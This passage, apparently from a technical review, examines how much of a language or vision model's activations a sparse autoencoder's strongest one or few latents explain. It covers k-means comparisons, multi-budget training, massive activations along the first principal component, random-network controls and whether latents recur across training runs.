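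Better reconstruction through search has not made latents more meaningful. *Shaped SAEs* reports that picking latents one after another improves the reconstruction of language model activations but not sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect known concepts. It also has not reduced feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate because a more specific one activates instead.

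Training with matching pursuit changes what the strongest latent represents, at least on simple data. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,000 latents and *k* = 10 on MNIST's handwritten digits. In the matching pursuit SAE, the latents with the highest average values looked like whole digits, and the algorithm tended to choose them in its early steps. Later steps added pen strokes. In TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the highest-valued latents were mostly strokes. Someone reading the strongest latent would therefore get roughly "a seven" from the matching pursuit SAE and "a slanted line" from the others. However, the first latent chosen may not end up with the largest value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, notes that matching pursuit can choose the same latent several times and add up its values.

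### Which comparisons are fair

Two top-1 scores are comparable if they differ in only one respect:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Truncation and refitting, same SAE | How far the encoder's values are from the best values for the kept latents |
| Refitting and greedy reselection with refitting, same SAE | Whether the largest latents are the ones that reconstruct best |
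| Truncation and training with *k* = 1 or 2 | What an SAE gains by specialising in a small budget |
| Training for several budgets and training for one, scored at that one | What flexibility costs |

The last two comparisons involve different dictionaries, so the SAEs should have the same number of latents and the same training data. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Choosing one latent out of 16,384 conveys 14 bits of information about the activation, and choosing one out of 16 million conveys about 24, not counting the coefficient.

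A high score for an SAE trained with *k* = 1 shows that a single direction per activation can give a good reconstruction if training is free to choose the directions for that purpose. It is weak evidence about the strongest latent of an ordinary SAE.

The limit on active latents should also apply to each input separately. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced SAEs that keep the largest values across a whole batch, which fixes only the average number of active latents. Some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. The inputs with very few were mostly the special token that marks the start of a text. An SAE limited to an average of two latents therefore has an advantage over one limited to two on every input, because it can use more latents on difficult inputs.

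### One active latent and k-means clustering

SAEs with *k* = 1 generalise k-means clustering, which, for groups $R_i$ with centres $\nu_i$, minimizes

$$\sum_i \sum_{x \in R_i} \|x - \nu_i\|^2$$

Budd and colleagues show that an autoencoder has exactly this loss if its encoder outputs 1 for the chosen latent and 0 for the rest, and its decoder columns are the centres. A *k* = 1 SAE replaces the fixed centre $\nu_i$ with $b + z_i(x)\, d_i$, where $z_i(x)$ can vary between activations in the group. If $z_i(x)$ cannot be negative, the group's reconstructions lie on a ray from the bias $b$.

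The free coefficient helps only if the group varies along that ray. Suppose the bias is zero and one group consists of $(8, 0)$ and $(12, 0)$. K-means returns $(10, 0)$ for both, with a squared error of 4 each, while a latent with direction $(1, 0)$ reconstructs both exactly. If the group is $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$ instead, the best single latent returns $(10, 0)$ for both, as k-means does.

A separate principal component analysis for each group would reconstruct either pair perfectly, because it fits a line through the group's centre in the direction the group varies most. Budd and colleagues prove that combining a k-means-like grouping with local principal components gives the most accurate autoencoder of its general type. They also trained TopK SAEs on 100 two-dimensional points drawn from three clusters. The SAEs consistently had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means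 with one local principal component.

Because the coefficient can vary, a *k* = 1 SAE can use one latent for two groups that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. K-means would put them in separate clusters. Sharing a latent is convenient if distance reflects the strength of one concept, but misleading if the groups represent different concepts.

Going from one latent to two makes the larger difference. An SAE with *k* = 1 has as many regions as latents, while with *k* = 2 each pair of latents can have its own region, so 16,384 latents allow up to about 134 million regions. This is why concepts tend to merge when *k* is too small. To represent French legal text, for example, a *k* = 1 SAE needs a separate latent for that combination, or it must leave out either the language or the subject.

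### An infinitely wide SAE

Gao and colleagues use the *k* = 1 case to argue that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is not always an improvement. If θ is the angle between the activation, measured from the bias, and the nearest decoder direction, the best coefficient leaves a share sin²θ of the squared length unexplained. Adding enough latents in every direction makes the largest θ arbitrarily small, so explained variance approaches 100%.

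This works for any data, including random noise, and doesn't require training. Gao and colleagues mention that in the limit of infinite width, their TopK SAEs would already be optimal at initialisation. Each latent would cover a tiny cone of activations, and its label could only describe the inputs that happened to fall in that cone, not how the network organises information.

The argument concerns the limit of very many latents, and SAEs of realistic size are far from it. Explaining 90% of an activation with one latent requires a direction within about 18 degrees of it. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions. If they were spread evenly over all directions, it would take more than 10^1,000 latents to have one that close to every activation. So if an SAE with a few thousand latents explains a lot with *k* = 1, the activations must be concentrated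 near relatively few directions. That is a finding about the data, but it doesn't show that people can name those directions.

A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs gives an idea of how slowly width helps. It predicts the normalised error, in effect the fraction of variance unexplained, from the number of latents *n* and the budget *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

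Setting *k* = 1 gives an explained variance of about 24% for 131,000 latents and 28% for 16 million. Setting *k* = 2 gives 33% and 41%. These are rough extrapolations, and the formula can't be right in the limit, because its second term leaves 27% of the variance unexplained at *k* = 1 however many latents there are, whereas by the geometric argument the unexplained share could fall to zero. Still, if the trend holds at practical sizes, adding a second latent raises explained variance more than a hundredfold increase in width does.

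### Training one SAE for several budgets

To reconstruct well with one latent and also with many, an SAE needs latent values that suit both cases. The cross-term formulas give $z_i + o_i$ as the best value for a latent on its own, but its value among the others is $z_i$, so the two agree only if the overlap $o_i$ is zero. Training for several numbers of active latents therefore favours strong latents that leave little for the others to add or cancel along their directions.

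Principal component analysis is the simplest case. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result about linear autoencoders trained to reconstruct the input from only their first few units, with the cutoff chosen at random. If the directions are perpendicular, this training recovers the principal components in order of variance, whereas the ordinary loss recovers only the space they span. That order is the same for every input, but an SAE's latents are ranked separately on each one. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016) proposed sorting the units by value on each input and reconstructing the input from a running total of their contributions.

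Gao and colleagues extended the study of this problem to language models in 2024 by training TopK SAEs with one *k* and testing them with another. Reconstruction improved with each added latent until slightly past the training *k*, then became substantially worse, which they interpreted as overfitting to *k*. To correct this, they introduced Multi-TopK, which adds a second loss term for a larger number of latents, for example the error with 4*k* latents at one-eighth weight. The error then fell steadily over the whole range, but reconstruction at *k* itself was slightly worse. Multi-TopK mainly improves reconstruction with more than *k* latents, since in this example neither loss term measures the error with fewer.

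HierarchicalTopK does include small budgets. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, average the error over every budget from 1 to *K*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the *j* largest latents. The strongest latent appears in all *K* terms and the weakest in only one, so training puts the most pressure on the strongest to be useful without help. On Gemma 2 2B, one SAE with 65,536 latents and *K* = 128 matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 latents. Using only every eighth budget, plus *k* = 1, worked equally well. Using only 1, 64 and 128 gave much worse results below 128, so the intermediate budgets matter.

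Balagansky and colleagues describe reconstruction at *k* = 1 as accurate but give no figure, and they trained no separate SAE for a budget below 32. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how the method performs with one or two latents against an SAE trained for that purpose. Their formula for unexplained variance also understates the error from dropping latents. It divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations, so it leaves out any constant error, including the average contribution of the dropped latents.

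They also found that cutting TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with *k* = 128 to smaller budgets made many more latents almost dead, meaning active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Those latents had been useful only alongside more strongly active ones. The HierarchicalTopK SAE kept significantly more of its latents in use.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) trains Matryoshka SAEs on activations from the image and text model CLIP, with budgets of active latents that double each time. At the smallest budgets, these SAEs reconstructed images slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained with *k* = 32 and then truncated, but they overtook it as the budget grew. In the loss as written in the paper, the budgets start at 2, so no term trains the strongest latent to reconstruct the input alone. The paper's best-known scores come from SAEs with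 many more active latents. The variant that gives smaller budgets more weight leaves only 0.7% of the variance unexplained, but with about 17% of its 6,144 latents active, or roughly 1,050 per image.

The name "Matryoshka" also covers SAEs whose dictionaries are nested. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the first 2,304 latents have to reconstruct the activations without the rest, as do the first 4,608, and so on up to 36,864. This limits which latents are available but not how many can be active, so scores for the smallest dictionary are not top-1 scores. Separately trained BatchTopK SAEs of matching sizes explained more variance than the nested dictionaries did. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared such nested dictionaries with ordinary SAEs cut down to the latents with the highest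 average squared value. The nested dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but the latents of the cut-down SAEs were more interpretable.

These designs don't necessarily help in applications either. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) tried HierarchicalTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in a document search system, found no effect on search performance, and went back to plain TopK.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gets a similar effect without adding budgets to the loss. It trains TopK SAEs on three vision models and penalizes the sum of the latents' values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio estimates how many latents are effectively active. Values of 3, 2.5 and 2.5 count as almost three latents, and values of 5, 1 and 1 as 1.8. The penalty made the largest latent much larger and the others fall off faster. When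 truncated, SAEs trained with the penalty had a lower error than ordinary ones, and the gap widened as fewer latents were kept. A classifier given only their few largest latents also identified the subject of an image more accurately.

They also tested a second penalty, which reduces only the values of latents that are not selected for a given image. It left the error after truncation about the same as in ordinary SAEs, but it made latents more monosemantic than the first penalty, which concentrates the values and most improved reconstruction from a few latents. The researchers measured monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For CLIP on ImageNet photos with *k* = 64, the average score rose from 0.464 to 0.505 with the second penalty and to 0.483 with the first.

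## Measurements: how much variance one or a few units capture

Few researchers have measured how much variance a single unit explains. In the best-known measurement, Heimersheim used clustering to test an argument for SAEs that he had initially found fairly convincing. SAEs can compress the 512 numbers in a Pythia-70M activation into about 100 active latents and still explain most of the variance, which might mean that activations are sums of a few properties, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. But SAEs might also achieve this if activations only form groups, in which case clustering should explain about as much variance.

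### One cluster per activation

He took the published scores of SAEBench's SAEs with about 4,000 or 16,000 latents for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. He then ran k-means with the same numbers of clusters on 100,000 or a million activations from web text. Since k-means assigns each activation to one cluster, he counted k-means as having one active latent.

In the first version of the results, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. Two readers, Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen, pointed out two problems. The larger one was that his formula differed from SAEBench's; the missing mean had little effect. With version A for both, clustering explains 72–87% of the variance, which is close to the simplest SAEs and below the better ones, which often exceed 90%.

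Engels ran a similar test on GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters. Clustering explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with *k* = 32 explained about 95%. In his earlier attempt, a TopK SAE needed *k* = 4 to do about as well as clustering.

This is odd, because a *k* = 1 SAE should be able to match k-means. Heimersheim confirmed this by using the cluster centres as the decoder directions of an SAE with one active latent, which scored slightly higher than the clustering itself. So good solutions with one active latent exist, but ordinary SAE training doesn't seem to find them. One commenter suspected the comparison was unfair, since k-means may pass over its data many times while SAEs often train on each activation only once.

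Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result is evidence neither for nor against SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, the clustering and SAE scores fall roughly on one line. The result is weak evidence about the strongest latent of an ordinary SAE, because k-means fits its centres to be used one at a time. It also may not extend to larger models, because the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs gave an explained variance of only 24–28% for *k* = 1. A commenter on the clustering experiment expected such a gap, because activations in small models mostly reflect the current token and so cluster easily, while those in larger models may belong to several groups at once.

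### Random data and dominant directions

Heimersheim also wondered whether 16,000 clusters might simply be enough to cover the space. A quick test on random data gave 70–85%, but he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the result.

Information theory rules out such scores if the data vary equally in all 512 dimensions. Choosing one of 16,384 clusters conveys 14 bits. For a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in *d* directions, no code of *R* bits can push the unexplained share below

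$$2^{-2R/d} = 2^{-28/512} \approx 0.96$$

so clustering could explain at most about 4% of the variance. If the 70–85% was not a bug, the random data probably varied mostly in a few directions. Another possibility is that there were hardly more data points than clusters, and the test scored the same points that it had used to place the centres.

A Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations as real activations contains no clusters and no sparse properties. If k-means explained 80% of its variance, a score of 80% on real activations would not be evidence that they contain clusters or sparse properties.

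Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that unusually large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which the activations vary most. One latent aligned with PC1 could then explain almost all the variance without capturing how ordinary tokens differ.

In one example, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Both figures can be true because the variance outside PC1 is at most about 0.12% of the total. The unexplained 33% of it can't exceed the SAE's entire error, which is 0.04% of the total variance.

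Delisle and Tan address this by removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the error on the remaining content by up to 33.9%. The share of variance along PC1 is also a useful baseline for the strongest latent, because a latent that explains 80% is unremarkable if PC1 explains 80% too.

### Vision models and satellite images

Studies of vision models seldom report scores for one or two active latents. Their figures for larger budgets vary so much between models that they are a poor guide to what one latent would explain:

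- *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) reports 94.3% with 12 active latents on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. A separate SAE with 96 active latents reached 96.8%.
- *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports about 75% with a budget of 20 at layer 11 of a large version of CLIP. Making the dictionary 64 times as large did not help, and the score fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.5%.
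- *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports 68–83% with 64 active latents, depending on the layer, for a smaller version of CLIP.

Very large activations are easy to reconstruct here too. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) compares SAE scores for all tokens with scores for outlier tokens, which are those with unusually large activations. In all 12 image models it covers, outlier tokens used fewer latents on average and had less of their variance unexplained. Three of the models show the range:

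| Model | Explained, all tokens | Active latents | Explained, outlier tokens | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 96.1% | 29.4 | 99.9% | 7.3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 82.4% | 29.3 | 95.8% | 14.2 |
| DeiT3-B | 78.5% | 32.3 | 89.9% | 10.2 |

A high top-1 score in a vision model could therefore come mainly from a small group of tokens.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs with as few as eight active units on vectors that represent 10-metre squares of land in satellite images. The SAEs reconstructed these vectors better than principal component analysis did with the same number of active units. However, matching the number doesn't constrain the two methods equally, because an SAE can choose different latents for each square, whereas principal component analysis used the same leading components for all of them.

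### Names in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measures what is left when an ordinary SAE keeps only its strongest latents. It uses GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with the name that occurs only once.

Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 of these prompts. About 87 latents were active on average. On 500 new prompts, the full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance. Munigety then kept only some of the latents, without refitting. One method kept the largest latents on each prompt. The other kept a fixed set that responded much more strongly to a name when it was the right answer than when it was the repeated name.

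| Latents kept | Largest on each prompt | Fixed set, most selective for names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 5 | not stated | 11.1% |
| 10 | 84% | 21.2% |
| 15 | not stated | 30.7% |
| 20 | 95% | not stated |

The strongest latent alone thus leaves three-quarters of the variance unexplained, although the full reconstruction is nearly perfect. The score is one minus the ratio of the error's variance to the activations' variance, so a constant error doesn't affect it. The same is true of Balagansky and colleagues' formula. If "variance" here means the total over all dimensions, version A would give the same scores or lower ones.

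The data also cover only one task, one token position and one layer of one small model. The 16 names, seven places, seven objects and two possible orders for the names allow only 23,520 different prompts. If each of these choices added its own vector to the activation, 43 directions would be enough to reconstruct every activation perfectly, so it is unsurprising that the score levels off at around 50 latents. Ordinary text varies in far more ways, so these percentages should not be expected to hold there.

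Munigety takes the gap between the columns to mean that the latents interpreted as names cover less than a third of what the activation encodes, and that the rest is spread over uninterpreted latents. But the columns are not directly comparable. The ten latents the paper lists individually belong to ten different names, and each is strongly active mainly when its own name is the answer. Keeping all fifteen name latents therefore probably leaves about one strong latent on most prompts. If so, the 31% is better compared with the 25% for the single largest latent than with the score for the fifteen largest. The 3.4% is low partly because a latent for one name contributes little when another name is the answer, which is the case on 15 out of 16 prompts.

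On this reading, a latent with a clear name label can explain about as much variance as the largest latent, or slightly more. The two may be different latents. A latent with a large constant value would rank first on every prompt but explain none of the variance under this formula.

### What removing the name latents does

Munigety also ablated the name latents, subtracting their contributions from the activation. Before any ablation, the model scored the right name about 3.7 higher than the wrong one on average. Ablating one latent reduced this margin by 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on other prompts. The labels therefore correctly predict which prompts each latent affects, even though most of the margin remains.

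Ablating fifteen latents at once reduced the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the right name still scored higher on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the network has redundant ways of solving the task.

That may be true, but the experiment is a weaker test of redundancy than it seems. If each prompt has only one strongly active name latent, ablating fifteen still removes only about one per prompt. The measured drop of 0.39 fits this, since ablating ten latents for ten of the 16 names, each worth 0.67 on its own prompts, should lower the average by about 0.42. Accuracy fell to 98.4% with the first ablation and stayed there, which matches one error in 64 prompts. A stronger test would ablate several latents that are active on the same prompt.

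The paper also reports that the most selective latents tend to have the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across ten latents. Selectivity here is a latent's average value when its name is the answer, divided by its average when the same name is the repeated one. This ratio can be very large when the second average is close to zero, as it was for Sid (321) and Eve (165). Without those two latents, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only −0.24. It is safer to conclude that extreme selectivity does not guarantee a large effect.

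Rewording the prompts showed more clearly that a latent can stay active while its effect shrinks. Munigety changed them to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to". The name latents stayed strongly active, averaging 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But ablating one reduced the margin on its own prompts by 0.42, compared with 0.89 in the matching test with the original wording. For Sid's latent, the reduction fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

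For names that were not in the training prompts, the strongest name latent was never one of the ten listed. Latent 103 was the strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, and two others were the strongest for the remaining four names. The SAE had already learned these more general latents, but a search for latents that picked out one of the original names missed them.

### Descriptions instead of latents

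Munigety took the idea of scoring interpretations by explained variance from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). That paper's method replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it, and a second model reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which gives an explained variance of about 30–40%. Reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error then raises it to 60–80%. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 38% to 71%.

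These scores are well above the 25% for GPT-2's strongest latent, but the comparison is misleading for several reasons:

- **The description is much longer than a label.** It runs to about 500 tokens, which can carry thousands of bits. Choosing one of Munigety's 1,024 latents conveys ten bits, plus the latent's value.
- **The decoder is much more powerful.** Instead of adding up fixed directions, the second language model can combine statements and use what it already knows about language to guess the rest.
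- **The activations have a different scale.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use version A but first scale every activation to length one, so large activations get no extra weight. In the earlier example with four activations, the same scaling would lower version A from 89% to 50%.
- **The data are different.** Their activations come from varied text and much larger models, while Munigety's come from one sentence template.

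In one test, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the score does not seem to depend on a hidden code in the wording. Condensing the description to two or three sentences reduced the score substantially, so much of it depends on detail that a short label would leave out.

That detail is often wrong. For example, descriptions of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about specifics. During training, the descriptions became considerably better at reconstructing activations, as measured by explained variance, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

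### An untrained network can score as well

Even when all of an SAE's latents together explain most of the variance, that doesn't show that the SAE has found something the network learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M to study how it distinguishes singular from plural. Nearly all of these SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance. As a control, they also trained SAEs on the model with its random weights from before training, and these explained about the same share.

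Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that training gives activations a structure more useful for producing language, without making them more regular. To support this, they note that the untrained model's token vectors are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with 512 independent dimensions. An SAE with 32 active latents could copy 32 of the 512 numbers in a vector, which account for 6.25% of the variance. Allowing for some latents that cover two numbers at once, they put the ceiling at 6.35%. The SAEs explained far more than this, so the activations must contain regularities that Gaussian noise lacks.

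The ceiling is much too low, because an SAE can copy different numbers for different inputs. Suppose it has two latents for each dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values. It needs only 1,024 latents, and TopK selects the 32 numbers furthest from zero. In a Gaussian vector of length 512, those 32 numbers hold about 32% of the variance on average.

A looser bound still supports the conclusion. There are about 2^298 ways to choose 32 latents from 8,192. For any one choice, a random vector is extremely unlikely to have most of its squared length in the span of those latents. Multiplying that probability by the number of choices gives a ceiling of about 66% on explained variance. The paper also gives a dictionary size of 32,768, for which the ceiling is about 72%. Both ceilings are below the measured 80–90%, so the SAEs could not have achieved these scores on Gaussian noise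 with equal variance in every direction.

The untrained model's token vectors are random but fixed, so every occurrence of "the" starts from the same vector. A few thousand common tokens make up most English text, and an SAE can use one latent for each of them and reconstruct its vector almost perfectly, even with *k* = 1. The SAEs in the study read activations from later in the network, where context also has an influence, but much of this repetition can survive.

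*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. SAEs reconstructed activations similarly well in trained and randomized models. When the researchers gave every token fresh Gaussian noise each time it occurred, so that repeated words no longer shared a vector, explained variance was often far lower. Latents in the randomized models also tended to respond to just one or a few tokens and, unlike those in the trained model, did not become less token-specific in later layers.

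The strongest latent in an untrained network can therefore explain much of the variance and even have an accurate label, such as "the word *the*", because it reflects repetition in the text, not anything the network learned. Attributing a high score to learning requires comparing it with the same measurement on a randomized network.

SAEs explain much more variance when their decoder directions are learned than when they are random, whether or not the network that produced the activations has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with ones whose random decoder directions stay fixed while the encoder trains. The normal version explained 80.5% of the variance, while versions with two kinds of random decoder explained 26.8% and 42.6%. Benson and colleagues found a similar gap on one of their satellite datasets, where normal SAEs left an eighth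 as much variance unexplained as SAEs with random decoders.

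## Retraining experiments: whether the strongest latents recur

A latent that explains much of an activation may still be an artifact of one training run, because SAE training starts from random weights and many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

### Matching latents between runs

To test whether a latent recurs, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The latents come out in a different order in each run, so researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They usually say that a latent recurs if its match in the other run has a similarity of at least 0.7.

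Studies differ slightly in how they match latents between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair latents one-to-one so that the average similarity is as high as possible, and also require the encoder directions to agree. Others match each latent to the nearest decoder direction in the other run, so two latents can have the same match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found nearly the same set of matched latents with one-to-one pairing as with nearest directions, so the choice seems to matter little.

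Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 between two latents is far above chance. But the agreement is not close. The angle is about 46 degrees, and the best scalar multiple of one latent would leave 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the other's squared length unexplained. The exact threshold may matter less than this suggests, because Paulo and Belrose found that similarities form two distinct groups, one high and one low.

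Latents with the same direction can also behave differently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. For example, a latent in one run might be active on French text, and a latent with the same direction in another run only on French legal text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring separate runs to produce approximately the same latent values as well as the same directions, apart from order and sign.

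### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and found that only 30% of the latents recurred when they retrained it with a different seed. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% recurred. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents that do not recur can still have good labels. The label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865 at predicting when its latent was active, compared with an average of 0.72, but the matched latent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

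The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated, for each latent, the share of other runs that contained a match. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE with the same number of latents, 16,384:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
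|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on latent values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but explains the least variance. Among TopK SAEs, a larger *k* improves reconstruction and reduces stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same trend over a wider range, with about 64% of latents stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and almost none at *k* = 256. These results don't show whether an SAE with *k* = 1 would be very stable, because the smallest *k* in either comparison is about 30. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled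 off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Retraining often changes the directions of latents within a subspace but not the subspace itself. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. When many directions share a plane, different sets of latents can describe it about equally well.

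Recurrence also distinguishes trained from untrained networks, which explained variance often fails to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' labels could still score highly.

### Why the most influential latents can recur least

These percentages count every latent equally, whether it dominates many activations or rarely appears. Delisle and Tan found that the most influential latents recurred less often than the rest in seven of the ten language models they tested, although one might expect the model and the data to determine the directions of these latents more firmly.

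They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 64 on activations from the middle layer of each model. They ablated each latent separately in the reconstruction and ranked the latents by how much this increased the model's next-token loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the five worst affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match.

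This ranking uses ablation effect over a whole body of text, not activation size on a single input, so the result does not directly measure how often top-1 latents recur. But the cause that Delisle and Tan identify is relevant to both rankings.

The cause is that a few tokens have extremely large activations. Early layers produce these activations, and later layers use the tokens as "attention sinks", which attract attention largely regardless of their content. In the middle layers of these models, the large activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1). An SAE has to reconstruct this component accurately, but can do so in many ways.

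Suppose an activation is $12v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction. A single latent along $v$ with a value of 12 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions $0.6v + 0.8u$ and $0.6v - 0.8u$, each with a value of 10, also reconstruct it exactly, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. Their $u$ parts cancel, and their $v$ parts add up to $12v$. Another run can replace $u$ with a direction perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. Its latents then have a cosine of only 0.36 with those of the first run, although both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so it does not favor any of these solutions.

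Delisle and Tan call latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run. Half of the SAEs also had one or two latents lying almost along PC1, and these recurred every time.

Tiles have large ablation effects because removing one breaks the cancellation. In the example, ablating one of the two latents leaves $6v \pm 8u$, so the activation gains a large component along $u$. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. Removing this part alone reproduced 88–100% of the average increase in loss in the four models for which they highlight the result. A large ablation effect can therefore come from breaking the cancellation between latents, even if the latent's direction represents nothing in particular.

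The reversal appears only at the very top of the ranking. The top 300 latents in GPT-2 recurred 60% of the time, more often than the dictionary as a whole (47%). The reversal also depends on the kind of ablation. When the researchers replaced a latent's active values with other active values of the same latent instead of zero, the top 50 in GPT-2 recurred 83% of the time, but those in Pythia-1.4B still recurred only 27.5% of the time.

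Ranking latents by their contribution to reconstruction can give the same result. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders (SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once) on Pythia-1.4B. They ranked latents by how much removing each one increased the squared error. Only about 3–4% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 60–73% of all latents. This ranking is closer to measuring which latents explain the most variance, although it is still over many inputs rather than within one.

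### Explained variance along PC1 and outside it

The large share of variance along PC1 also makes explained variance hard to interpret. The reconstruction error has one part along PC1 and another perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up. The same is true of the activation's distance from the mean. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into

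$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

where each term on the right divides the error in its part of the space by the variance in that part. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so the factor is about 890. The SAE left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, and multiplying by 890 gives the 33% unexplained outside PC1 mentioned earlier.

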